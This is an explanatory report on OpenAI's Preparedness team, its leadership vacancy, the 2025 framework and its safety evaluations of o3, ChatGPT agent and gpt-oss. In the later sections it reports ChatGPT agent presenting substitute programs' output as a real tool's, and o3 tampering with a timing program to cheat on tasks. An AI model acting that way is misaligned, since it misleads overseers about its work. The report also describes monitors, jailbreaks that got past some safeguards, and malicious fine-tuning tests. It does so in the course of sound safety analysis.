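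GPT-4o was still rated "medium" overall because of persuasion. The team compared the model's political articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers. The model was no more persuasive than the writers overall, but it did better in three of twelve cases, just enough to cross a threshold the team had set in advance.

### MLE-bench

A model that can do AI research could help build more capable successors, but the team's early tests of this part of model autonomy were limited. The tests for GPT-4o included ten attempts at machine learning tasks from METR, an outside evaluation group, and the model failed all ten.

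In October 2024, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues introduced a much larger test, *MLE-bench*. They chose 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model from a set of data. The subjects included the breakdown of mRNA vaccines and the text of ancient scrolls. They estimated that, excluding the time to train a model, an experienced engineer would need under two hours to produce a sensible solution to each of the 22 easiest contests and more than ten hours for each of the 15 hardest.

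An AI agent, a model that can take actions such as writing and running code, had 24 hours for each contest. Chan and colleagues compared its entry with those of the human competitors and awarded medals by Kaggle's rules. To earn a bronze medal, the agent had to finish in the top 40 percent of a small contest or the top 10 percent of a very large one. The main score was the percentage of attempts that earned any medal.

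The best agent at the time used o1-preview, an early version of o1, and earned a medal in 16.9 percent of its attempts. Given eight tries at each contest, it earned at least one medal in 34.1 percent of the contests. Agents did well where a standard approach worked but struggled to find and fix their own mistakes.

The results also depended on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. GPT-4o earned medals in 8.7 percent of attempts with a scaffold built for Kaggle, but in 4.4 percent and 0.8 percent with two general-purpose ones. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), which still treats MLE-bench as a major benchmark, also reports large differences between scaffolds. The Preparedness team could therefore have badly underestimated a model by testing it with the wrong scaffold.

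Chan and colleagues proposed the test as a measure of model autonomy under OpenAI's framework and similar policies at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It let OpenAI compare its models directly with skilled people on work close to OpenAI's own. But OpenAI wrote the 2023 framework before the test existed, so it sets no medal rate for "medium" or "high" risk, and the team and the SAG had to judge what a score of 16.9 percent meant.

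### How the job changed

OpenAI's later job advertisements suggest that the team took on more than testing. The company was advertising for a researcher by March 2026, a data scientist by June and a threat modeler by July. None of the three advertisements has a posting date, and OpenAI may have written some of the text much earlier.

The researcher and data scientist advertisements have the same description of the team. Its mission was to predict what frontier models would be able to do, "with an eye towards misuse risks", and to have procedures and partnerships ready to deal with the dangers. Mądry had described the job in similar terms in December 2023. But OpenAI now called the team "an important part" of Safety Systems, which had been separate from Preparedness when he spoke.

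OpenAI's job listing *Threat Modeler, Preparedness* called Preparedness a "critical Safety Research team", though the post was still in Safety Systems. The team's work now explicitly included misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. The recruit would work out how a model could contribute to extreme harm, including through biological attacks, cyberattacks or a loss of human control. The team also set targets for safeguards and worked with other staff to meet them.

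The other two posts show how the team divided testing from protection. OpenAI wanted the researcher to design capability evaluations, keep existing ones up to date, and supply evidence for system cards. OpenAI's *Data Scientist, Preparedness* describes a job measuring how often the company's safeguards missed harmful requests or blocked harmless ones. That job also included studying customer complaints, whereas the October 2023 hiring notice was mostly about evaluations and forecasts.

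The mission may have widened only after Scandinaro became head in February 2026, so the advertisements are poor evidence of what the staff did during the vacancy.

### How many people worked on Preparedness?

OpenAI does not seem to have published a headcount after Mądry gave a figure of four in December 2023. Its December 2025 advertisement for a new head, *Head of Preparedness*, described only a "small, high-impact team". In March 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) still relied on a rough estimate of how many people AI companies employed on safety.

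The credits for the team's work give a better idea of its size in 2024, but none of them is a staff list.

| Work | Date | People credited | Why the number is a poor headcount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology trial | January 2024 | 13 authors | Only eight also appear in GPT-4o's credits |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 42 core contributors | Combines preparedness with other safety and policy work |
| o1 | September 2024 | 17 people under "Preparedness Evaluations" | Leaves out managers and people on other projects |
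| MLE-bench | October 2024 | 12 authors | Covers one project and includes Mądry and Weng |

The o1 list is the closest match to the team. It has 18 names if we add Patwardhan, whom OpenAI listed with the safety leads. Mądry had planned for a team of 15 to 20.

That could be too high. Three of the 17 also appear among the people who developed o1's reasoning, so they may not have worked on Preparedness full time. The list also includes Jonathan Uesato, although Goldman had named him in August 2024 among researchers who had already left OpenAI.

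The estimate could also be too low, because five of MLE-bench's 12 authors do not appear anywhere in o1's credits. If all five belonged to the team, it had more than 20 members. A range of about 15 to 25 members in autumn 2024 allows for error in either direction.

Staff outside the team also contributed. Yonadav Shavit worked on national security policy at OpenAI and helped write the updated framework, according to *Yonadav Shavit (Yo)*, a profile by the AI safety research program MATS.

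### Did the staff last longer than the heads?

The staff changed less than the leadership in 2024, mainly because Patwardhan and Liu stayed. Both were apparently on the team in October 2023, and both worked on o1 and MLE-bench a year later. By then Mądry had moved to other research and Weng was about to leave.

The wider group is harder to judge. Of the 17 people on the o1 list, nine were also core contributors to GPT-4o's preparedness, safety and policy work, and three more had helped with its system card. But the card came out only a month before o1, so a large overlap is not surprising.

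Starting the comparison with the earlier biology trial covers a longer period and shows less stability. Only five of the trial's 13 authors appear in o1's credits: Patwardhan, Liu, Mądry, Neil Chowdhury and Joost Huizinga. Another author, Todor Markov, was among the departures Goldman reported in August 2024. Chowdhury also left OpenAI, according to a note in a later version of the MLE-bench paper.

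However, a name missing from the credits does not always mean that the person had left OpenAI. Natalie Cone worked on the biology trial and is not in o1's credits, but she was still at the company when she interviewed Quiñonero Candela in July 2025.

The credits cover only the period before the vacancy and do not show whether Patwardhan and Liu remained on the team in 2025. In July of that year, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, advised OpenAI in its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) to "rebuild lost safety team capacity". The advice concerned OpenAI's safety staff in general, so it does not establish that the Preparedness team had shrunk.

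Sandhini Agarwal's work links the two years more clearly. She worked on safety for GPT-4o, was one of o1's eight safety leads alongside Patwardhan, and was leading the SAG by the time Quiñonero Candela gave up leadership of the Preparedness team.

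## Who held the team's duties once it had no head?

In April 2025, about three weeks after Quiñonero Candela stopped leading the Preparedness team, an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that the company had recently restructured its safety organization. It had put "all governance" under the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which Sandhini Agarwal chaired, and had spread the preparedness work over several teams. OpenAI had therefore named nobody to lead the work of producing the evidence about dangerous models that the SAG judged.

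### The April 2025 reorganization

The spokesperson said Agarwal was "functionally heading up all of the governance work", including decisions about which safeguards were necessary. That gives Agarwal more authority than the framework OpenAI published the same day, which lets the Safety Advisory Group recommend safeguards but leaves the decision to the company's leadership. The spokesperson probably meant that Agarwal led the group's assessments.

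The preparedness teams worked on capabilities, evaluations and safety mitigations, among other things. The spokesperson did not say who led them. This was a change from December 2023, when OpenAI promised "a dedicated team to oversee technical work", according to a summary that Zvi quoted. In December 2025 the company advertised for someone to lead the Preparedness team, so the team most likely survived while other groups took on part of its work, though it is unclear which part.

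Agarwal took over the SAG while Quiñonero Candela was still head of Preparedness, so OpenAI had apparently begun to separate governance from the head's job before he left it. The spokesperson did not say when OpenAI divided up the technical work, which could have been a response to Quiñonero Candela's departure.

The separation had one clear advantage, in that the same person no longer both chaired the SAG and ran Preparedness, as Quiñonero Candela apparently had. But neither version of the framework requires the two jobs to be separate, and OpenAI's leadership could combine them again.

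### How the duties changed on paper

OpenAI's 2023 framework gave most of the routine work to the Preparedness team by name, but the 2025 framework never mentions the team. The closest it comes is the sentence "Our team develops or adopts evaluations", without saying which team. The 2025 framework makes the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) responsible for overseeing how OpenAI designs, carries out and follows the framework, "in partnership with the safety organization leader".

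| Duty | 2023 framework | 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring what models can do | Preparedness team | "Our team", not identified |
| Reporting | Preparedness team, every month, to the SAG, leadership and the board | No named author; a report to the SAG before each launch the framework covers |
| Forecasting risks | Preparedness team | Nobody named |
| Asking for urgent review | Preparedness team | "We" |
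| Proposing changes to the framework | Preparedness team or any other team | Nobody named; the SAG reviews proposals |
| Running safety drills | Preparedness team, when the SAG calls for them | Nobody named; OpenAI gave drills lower priority |
| Recommending what to do | SAG | SAG |
| Deciding | CEO or a person the CEO designates | CEO or a person the CEO designates |
| Overseeing the decision | Board | Board, through its Safety and Security Committee |

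The last three rows hardly change. Almost all the duties that lost a named owner are technical, and these duties were the main source of the head's influence.

The timing of reports also changed. The 2023 framework required the team to report every month, whether or not OpenAI was about to release anything. The 2025 framework ties reports mainly to launches, which works better for testing than for forecasting because a launch gives testers a deadline. OpenAI could still examine a model during development if its forecasts justified it, and the SAG was supposed to recommend investments that upcoming models would need. But nobody had to send the SAG a forecast by a set date. Without a head to insist on forecasts, busy staff could put them off more easily than a report that was holding up a launch.

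OpenAI's 2025 framework also dropped the 2023 version's provision that directors would receive documents without asking for them. Under the new version, the Safety and Security Committee has "visibility into processes" and can require reports from leadership, so its members may need to know enough to ask. OpenAI also removed a clause under which leadership consulted the board when appointing the SAG's members and chair.

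The framework's list of twelve key changes does not mention that the team's name was left out, and it describes the new governance section only as a clarification. OpenAI may have had an innocent reason for the omission, since it had just reorganized its safety staff and a policy that names no team does not need rewriting after every reorganization.

### Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports

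OpenAI replaced the 2023 scorecard with two documents, a Capabilities Report on what a model can do and a Safeguards Report on how OpenAI will stop it from causing severe harm. OpenAI's 2025 announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, describes Capabilities Reports as the renamed scorecard.

The scorecard rated risk at four levels, while a Capabilities Report helps OpenAI judge only whether a model has crossed the High or Critical threshold in one of three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI also stopped judging safeguards by rerunning the same capability tests on the model with its safeguards in place, an approach it now called flawed. The Safeguards Report was meant to assess each safeguard separately.

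For a new model that might help someone make a biological weapon, the process would go as follows:

1. OpenAI runs automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations, on a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous questions. Each test has a score, fixed in advance, that suggests the model may have crossed a threshold.
2. The results go into a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to read them, such as a weakness in a test.
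3. The SAG reads the report. It can find that the model has crossed the threshold or that it has not, or it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts.
4. If the model has reached High, a Safeguards Report lists the ways it could cause severe harm, the protections against each, evidence of how well they work, and the risk that remains.
5. The SAG recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further, or changing the safeguards or the terms of release. The CEO or the CEO's designee then decides.

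OpenAI did not say who writes the Capabilities Report or the Safeguards Report. The framework specifies what goes into the Capabilities Report and who receives it, but not who prepares or signs it. For the Safeguards Report, it says only that "we" compile the information. The split between evaluation and mitigation teams suggests different people wrote the two reports, but the spokesperson did not confirm this.

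Authorship matters because the SAG mostly sees what the testers give it. It can ask for more evidence or an independent expert's opinion, and it approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm. The SAG could use these powers to catch a poor test, but only if it noticed that a reassuring score came from a weak test. The testers would be best placed to notice this, and the framework does not put anyone in charge of them.

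### Agarwal, Heidecke and the technical staff

Agarwal was an experienced choice for the SAG. She had been a policy researcher at OpenAI since January 2020, according to The Org's undated profile *Sandhini Agarwal*. She led the analysis of bias in GPT-3, an early language model, and developed the company's first content filter. She had studied philosophy and symbolic systems, a Stanford program that combines computing with the study of the mind. Her background therefore covered releasing models responsibly as well as testing them, which fits a job weighing other people's evidence.

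Agarwal may have chaired the SAG for the whole vacancy. A one-year term starting in mid-February 2025 would have ended just after OpenAI found a new head in early February 2026. But the 2025 framework sets the one-year term for SAG members and specifies only that the chair should rotate, so OpenAI could have replaced her sooner.

Johannes Heidecke, Weng's successor as head of Safety Systems, came closest to taking over the technical side. He joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst, and his work includes the preparedness evaluations, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Singapore Conference on AI's *Johannes Heidecke* (2025), a Singapore government conference page, still listed him as head of Safety Systems eleven days after the new framework came out. He is very likely the "safety organization leader" whom the framework makes the SAG's partner, although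 it does not name him.

Heidecke also publicly gave a forecast of the kind the Preparedness team used to be responsible for. In June 2025 he said OpenAI expected some successors of its reasoning model o3 to reach the High level for biological risk, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). OpenAI was already increasing its testing and adding precautions. Someone at the company was therefore still forecasting this risk three months into the vacancy. The interview does not show who made the forecast or whether the SAG had asked for it.

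Heidecke had a much larger job than the head of Preparedness. He was also responsible for work on model alignment, which aims to make models behave as people intend, and on rules for rewarding good behavior in training. OpenAI had a similar arrangement in 2024, when Weng ran Safety Systems and led Preparedness jointly with Quiñonero Candela, but it named no one to share the leadership of Preparedness with Heidecke.

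It is less clear who led the daily technical work. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says it could do multi-step research, operate a web browser and run commands on a computer. The company treated it as High for biological risk as a precaution. Keren Gu, whom Fortune (2025) called a safety researcher, explained that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could guide a novice but had turned on the safeguards anyway. Gu knew the decision well enough to defend it in public, but that does not show that she led the team. Patwardhan, who had run much of its daily work in 2024, may still have been doing so.

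Agarwal and Heidecke both stayed at OpenAI until after the vacancy. They had left by mid-August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

### Who else sat on the SAG?

OpenAI did not name the SAG's other members in the 2025 framework, and the group's size is unknown. The framework describes it as a cross-functional group of "OpenAI leaders", while the announcement published the same day describes it as a team of "internal safety leaders".

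The difference could affect the advice the CEO received. A group drawn from the whole company, roughly what Mądry had described to the Senate, could include executives who wanted a product released as well as people who understood how customers would use it. A group of safety leaders would face less commercial pressure, but its members might be judging their own departments' work. Heidecke would have been in that position if he was a member, which is not known.

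A former employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures was "very siloed" inside OpenAI and that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or "who was working on it". The employee had left by April 2025, so the confusion probably began before the vacancy. The 2025 framework allows staff to request a summary of a model's test results and of the SAG's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive information. An employee could use this to learn about a particular model, but not to find out who was responsible for testing it.

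### A committee instead of a head

Preparedness had changed leaders three times in its first eighteen months, and each time it lost someone who knew how earlier decisions were made. A committee made sense after that, because the SAG could lose one member and keep working. Its members served for a year, and leadership could reappoint some of them to preserve what they had learned.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, an outside review by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria, many of them based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI received 90 percent for its advisory committee, the highest of the twelve companies, but zero on whether it had an executive in charge of risk.

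Anthropic's results were almost the opposite, at 10 percent for an advisory committee and 75 percent for a risk executive. Its Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant training and deployment decisions and oversees how the company carries out its policy, including whether the work has enough resources. OpenAI acknowledged that its two new reports paralleled those in Anthropic's policy, but it did not create an equivalent officer. On governance overall, Anthropic scored 49 percent and OpenAI 35 percent, against a median of 20 percent.

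Stelling and colleagues based these scores on written commitments, and the 2025 framework does not mention a head of Preparedness, so filling the vacancy would not have changed OpenAI's score unless the company also rewrote the policy. Even a full-time head would have had much less formal power than Anthropic's officer.

The SAG's independence is a bigger concern. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined what the policy allows, encourages, requests or demands of the people it covers. They found that the CEO or a designee appoints the SAG, can overrule or bypass it, and controls the resources for the work. Yearly terms add to this dependence, because leadership could drop a difficult member by not reappointing them.

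Coggins and colleagues overstate the case in two places. They treat the power to appoint the SAG as power to choose who runs risk evaluations, but the SAG reviews evaluations and does not run them. They also write that the CEO co-leads the board's Safety and Security Committee, but OpenAI had announced in September 2024 that Altman was no longer a member, as Obsolete reported. The board was therefore more independent of him than they suggest.

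The board committee was still poorly placed to do the missing head's job. Its chair, Zico Kolter, said in an Associated Press interview carried by Fortune that it dealt with "the entire swath of safety and security issues". These ranged from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that damage people's mental health. A committee with such a broad remit can stop a release, but it cannot check every week whether a biology test is ready.

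The 2025 framework makes the CEO or a designee responsible for resources and for the final decision, but there was a gap in accountability below that level. If a weak test had let a dangerous model through, the testers could have said that the SAG accepted their report, and Agarwal could have replied that the SAG relied on them. Heidecke would have borne the most responsibility, but Preparedness was only one part of his job.

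## Did the framework keep working without a head?

The framework mostly kept working. Between April and December 2025, OpenAI kept testing its main models against the 2025 framework, and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) kept judging the results. In July the company treated a model as High for the first time and added safeguards to match. Critics accused OpenAI of weakening its commitments and rushing its tests, but most of what they objected to began while the Preparedness team still had a head.

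### o3 and o4-mini

OpenAI released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025, the day after it published the framework. In the models' system card, OpenAI (2025) reported that the SAG had found that neither model reached the High threshold in any Tracked Category.

OpenAI's models came closest to the High threshold in biology. Versions trained not to refuse could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but the threshold concerns help for novices. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of providing that help and that it expected them to cross the threshold soon.

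OpenAI tested cybersecurity skills with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into deliberately flawed software to find hidden text. Given 12 attempts at each, o3 solved 59 percent of the professional-level challenges. But neither model could complete an attack on a simulated company network unless testers supplied part of the code. In tests of AI self-improvement, o3 reproduced 44 percent of a set of code changes by OpenAI staff, but scored only 18 percent on replicating published AI research from scratch.

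Without a High finding, the framework required no Safeguards Report. OpenAI still added a monitor, a second model that checks answers about biology and chemistry and can block them. In a simulation, the monitor missed four of the 309 conversations that testers had flagged as unsafe. The simulation did not include attackers who change tactics after the monitor blocks them.

The process for o3 looked much as it had in January, when Quiñonero Candela was still head. That month, OpenAI reported that the SAG had recommended a "medium" rating for o3-mini, and it published the reasons. However, o3 is a poor test of how OpenAI managed without a head. The company evaluated the model throughout its training, so some of the work had probably begun before he left in late March.

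### ChatGPT agent: was it High?

ChatGPT agent is a better test because OpenAI released it on 17 July, almost four months into the vacancy. It was the first product that the company classed as High for biological risk, according to Fortune.

OpenAI had no single result that put the model over the threshold. Most of the evidence came from versions that did not refuse dangerous questions.

| Biology test | How ChatGPT agent did | Comparison |
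|---|---|---|
| 350 questions on fixing virology experiments | No better than earlier models | Every model tested beat the human average of 40 percent |
| 108 questions on errors in laboratory instructions | Better than the other models | Below the median of 42 percent for scientists with doctorates |
| Questions on practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | Above 63 percent, a score that would beat about four in five experts | Below the 80 percent that experts reached by consensus |
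| Ten very hard questions that needed long literature searches | Four correct | o3 averaged 1.5 |
| Tasks chosen by seven biosecurity experts | Average success of about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10 | Weaker on tasks that required using tools |

SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, ran the literature-search test and found that the agent was about as capable as o3 on tasks that needed few sources and better on tasks that needed many. SecureBio thought this advantage would be particularly useful to someone planning an attack. The agent could also combine several parts of a complex request in one conversation.

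The model was unreliable in other ways. When it could not install a biological design tool, it wrote substitute programs and presented their output as the tool's. The seven experts found mistakes that could set back a moderately experienced attacker by months. They thought the model would most help graduate students and researchers from neighboring fields, and that a beginner would still need laboratory skills.

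OpenAI argued for calling the model High without definitive evidence because earlier models were already close to the threshold. Each recent model had been only slightly better than the last, but several small improvements could together push a model past the threshold without any one of them looking decisive. The SAG recommended treating the launch as High, and OpenAI did so.

This was a sensible use of the framework, which lets the SAG weigh all the evidence instead of relying on test scores alone. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision as the kind of precaution that new technologies need. The decision also fulfilled the forecast that OpenAI made in April and Heidecke repeated in June.

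If the agent was about as capable as o3 on most of SecureBio's tasks, the case for precaution with o3 in April was nearly as strong as the case for precaution with the agent. In April, a version of o3 that could browse the web and did not refuse scored 43 percent on the laboratory-instructions test, just above the median expert. OpenAI later lowered that figure after removing more questions whose answers the model could have looked up. The SAG may have been right both times, but little separated "not High" from "High", and the classification had large consequences for safeguards.

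OpenAI did not treat the agent as High in the other two categories. The agent performed about as well as o3 in cybersecurity and showed no improvement in AI research. Someone was also maintaining the tests as well as running them, since the company had replaced its capture-the-flag challenges with a harder set, on which models scored roughly 30 to 50 percent lower.

### ChatGPT agent: were the safeguards good enough?

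The High designation required a Safeguards Report. OpenAI and outside experts worked out the steps an attacker would take to turn a known respiratory virus into a weapon, and identified which steps were essential and where a model could help. The company concluded that an attacker would need to keep questioning the model for weeks or months.

The framework's threshold concerns novices. The experts also saw a danger that the model could directly help people who already had expertise, and OpenAI prepared for that too.

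It then put several layers of protection around the model:

- **Training.** OpenAI trained the model to refuse all help with weapons and never to give detailed instructions on biology that someone could use for either good or harm.
- **Monitoring.** A fast program picks out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model decides whether each answer is safe to show. They check users' messages, the agent's use of tools and its final answers.
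- **Enforcement.** Software and human reviewers look for people trying to make a biological threat. OpenAI can ban them and, in extreme cases, tell the police.
- **Repairs after launch.** A team fixes newly discovered jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and OpenAI pays selected researchers to find them.
- **Security.** OpenAI restricts and monitors access to the model's weights to prevent theft.

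No layer was reliable alone. The trained model responded safely to 88 percent of the hardest prompts from biologists acting as attackers, compared with 78 percent for o4-mini. On deliberately difficult examples, the reasoning monitor caught about 84 percent of the dangerous material, and about a third of what it flagged was harmless. OpenAI accepted these false alarms to catch more real dangers. An attacker would have to get past both the model and the monitor and avoid a ban.

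Sixteen testers with relevant doctorates submitted 179 sets of conversations, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. In each case, the company either fixed the problem or reviewed the content and judged it acceptable. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven universal attacks, which work across many dangerous questions. OpenAI patched them all and planned to send the institute the updated system, so the institute had apparently not yet checked the final version when OpenAI published its results.

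FAR.AI, a research organization, spent 40 hours testing the system and found three ways past some of its defenses but none past all of them. It judged the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models it had tested. But it warned that OpenAI relied so heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use that the monitoring could be a single point of failure.

OpenAI also gave people with scientific training outside biology one-hour quizzes on making two biological agents, with and without ChatGPT agent. On the toxin abrin, the average score was 44.7 percent without ChatGPT agent and 50.5 percent with it. On anthrax, the average was 37.8 percent without it and 36.9 percent with it.

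The trial had the same weakness as the team's GPT-4 study from January 2024, because OpenAI designed it to detect only a large effect and it could have missed a moderate one. The company set its benchmark at 0.6 standard deviations and found no sign that the agent's help exceeded it. OpenAI nevertheless cited the trial as evidence that people could not gradually extract dangerous information, even though the quiz lasted an hour and the company's own threat model assumed weeks or months of effort.

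The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) found that the safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk. OpenAI acknowledged that someone might still discover a universal jailbreak after launch, but expected this to be difficult and planned to respond quickly. The decision was reasonable given how many kinds of tests supported it, though OpenAI published only a summary of the Safeguards Report and withheld details that could help attackers. The company had begun working on these protections more than a year earlier, before the vacancy. The staff and the SAG deserve credit for finishing the work, but the July launch is not evidence that they could have started it without a head.

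### GPT-5, gpt-oss and cybersecurity

In August OpenAI extended the biological safeguards to its main product. It treated gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in GPT-5, as High for biology and chemistry, as it had ChatGPT agent. It also introduced "safe-completions", a method of training models to avoid producing prohibited content. The framework allows OpenAI to reuse safeguards from one model to the next, so later decisions are faster than the first.

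The same month, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone could download. Most of the agent's protections would have been useless for these models, because OpenAI cannot monitor or ban people who run a model on their own computers, and those people can train it to stop refusing requests. The safety of the release therefore depended mainly on what the models could do for someone who wanted to misuse them.

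OpenAI estimated this by further training the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, a method it called malicious fine-tuning. The SAG concluded that even this version did not reach High, and OpenAI released the weights.

METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, which went to OpenAI's researchers and the SAG. OpenAI had limited the recommendations to additional tests or better ways of bringing out dangerous capabilities, and had to be able to carry them out within 14 business days. This ruled out proposals such as a months-long laboratory study.

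By November, OpenAI's attention had moved to cybersecurity. Its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 76 percent of capture-the-flag challenges, compared with 27 percent for GPT-5 in August. OpenAI still rated the new model below High. In December it warned that upcoming models could reach High and said it would plan as though each new one might. It was strengthening its monitoring and preparing to give vetted defenders wider access to its models' capabilities.

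The warning proved well founded. OpenAI later treated even GPT-5.5 Instant as High in cybersecurity, a first for that series.

### What did the 2025 framework loosen?

Experts were divided about the new framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that some welcomed its clearer risk categories. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a newsletter article, called the framework clearly better than the old one, partly because it explained more sensibly how tests and safeguards fit together. But the article said the framework did not specify how confident OpenAI had to be in its safeguards. The SAG had to decide for itself whether finding and fixing seven universal attacks on ChatGPT agent was enough.

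Critics focused most on persuasion, which OpenAI removed from the Tracked Categories. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organization that fights manipulated media, called the removal a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, an AI ethics researcher, argued that persuasion could be extremely dangerous for children or for people in authoritarian states.

OpenAI said in the framework that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which requires mass casualties or enormous economic damage. It thought many of the problems persuasion raises needed society-wide solutions. The company would instead rely on its rules against political manipulation and on investigations of misuse after release. A safety researcher at another organization told Goldman and Kahn anonymously that this was reasonable, since persuasion is hard to test before a launch.

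OpenAI had a fair case for treating persuasion differently from biological weapons, but doing so ended a regular measurement that had been producing results, including "medium" ratings for GPT-4o and o3-mini. Investigating misuse after release can find a propaganda campaign only once it has begun.

OpenAI gave safety drills lower priority, saying that continuous testing of its safeguards was more durable. Such red teaming shows whether a safeguard holds, but not whether people know what to do when it fails, which a drill would test. OpenAI did something close to a small drill before launching ChatGPT agent, when it sent two days of its testers' conversations through its enforcement system and staff reviewed and banned the accounts. That tested how the company would handle dangerous users, but not how its leaders would respond to a sudden discovery about a model.

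#### The clause about rivals

Under the new framework, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It can then make the change only if it meets three conditions:

1. It judges that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
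2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said the clause showed that competition governed the company's decisions, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". OpenAI, however, included the third condition explicitly to avoid such a race.

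The conditions limit how OpenAI can use the clause, and the second would make it hard to use quietly. But OpenAI itself judges whether the first is met, and it could satisfy the third by being only slightly safer than a reckless competitor. Two companies with similar clauses could also keep lowering their standards in response to each other. OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause in 2025.

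Goldman and Kahn also described OpenAI's willingness to release "high risk" models with safeguards as a change from its earlier limit of "medium". The change is smaller than it sounds, because under the 2023 framework safeguards could already lower a model's rating from "high" to "medium".

#### Fine-tuned models

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", although he was happy overall that it had updated the framework. He objected that OpenAI no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. A model that knows a moderate amount about viruses could become much more dangerous with extra training in virology. The 2023 framework had promised such tests, but the 2025 framework mentions them only for models whose weights OpenAI plans to release.

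OpenAI had already fallen short of the older promise. It had fine-tuned an older, weaker model and had never reported fine-tuning results for o1 or o3-mini, according to Goldbach's *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (2025), which reproduces a Financial Times article. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* noted that the o3-mini report gave a fine-tuning result only for GPT-4o. OpenAI replied that there was no agreed method for such tests and that it was confident its own methods were the best it could manage.

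For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI did use versions trained not to refuse. This training does not add specialist knowledge, so it answers only part of Adler's criticism. The gpt-oss tests came much closer to what he wanted and showed that OpenAI could do this work during the vacancy. But OpenAI was releasing the weights of gpt-oss, and Adler was also concerned about its most capable models, whose weights it kept private.

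None of these changes is good evidence of the vacancy's effects. Quiñonero Candela had helped prepare the framework before he left, and there is no sign that anyone altered the text in the three weeks before OpenAI published it. The missing tests of o1 and o3-mini also date from his time in the post.

### Did OpenAI rush its tests?

On 11 April 2025, five days before the release of o3, Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summarized a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the process. Some testers had less than a week to examine o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had worked on GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. People familiar with the matter blamed competition for the shorter testing.

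OpenAI said automated tests and other efficiencies had reduced the time it needed. Heidecke, the head of Safety Systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are".

Automation can explain why some tests became faster, but not why outside experts would need less time to explore an unfamiliar model. OpenAI's system card for o3 partly supports the critics. METR worked on the two models for 15 days, longer than the worst cases in the newspaper's report but far short of six months. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, ran some of its sabotage tests only once and could not get results for o3 on others. The card attributes this to "operational constraints", which may or may not mean a lack of time.

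METR did not think that o3 posed significant catastrophic risks, but it found the model more capable than it had expected from earlier trends. It also found that o3 tried to cheat in about 1 percent of its attempts at tasks. In one coding exercise, the model tampered with the program that timed its work. METR cautioned that outside testers can give only limited assurances if they see a model after training has finished.

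A second complaint was that OpenAI tested checkpoints, earlier versions of a model, and then released something slightly different. The company told the Financial Times that the versions were "basically identical". For o3, it also ran a final round of automated tests on the version it intended to launch and gave outside testers access to that version, but METR's published results came from earlier checkpoints. Relying on checkpoint tests is fairly safe when a model is far below a threshold, but riskier when it is close to one, as o3 was in biology.

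The time pressure began before the vacancy. Employees had complained about rushed tests in July 2024, when Mądry was head, and the work that testers described to the Financial Times had probably begun under Quiñonero Candela. A head could have asked for more time in April, but OpenAI's leadership decided when to launch.

### GPT-4.1 without a system card

OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a family of models aimed mainly at software developers, on 14 April without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", according to AllSides (2025). The next day, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its preparedness findings with each frontier release, which still allowed it to omit them for models it did not consider frontier, such as GPT-4.1.

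GPT-4.1 scored 21.4 percentage points higher than GPT-4o on a software engineering test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand*. But SplxAI, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, found GPT-4.1 three times more likely than its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow deliberate misuse, CyberScoop reported.

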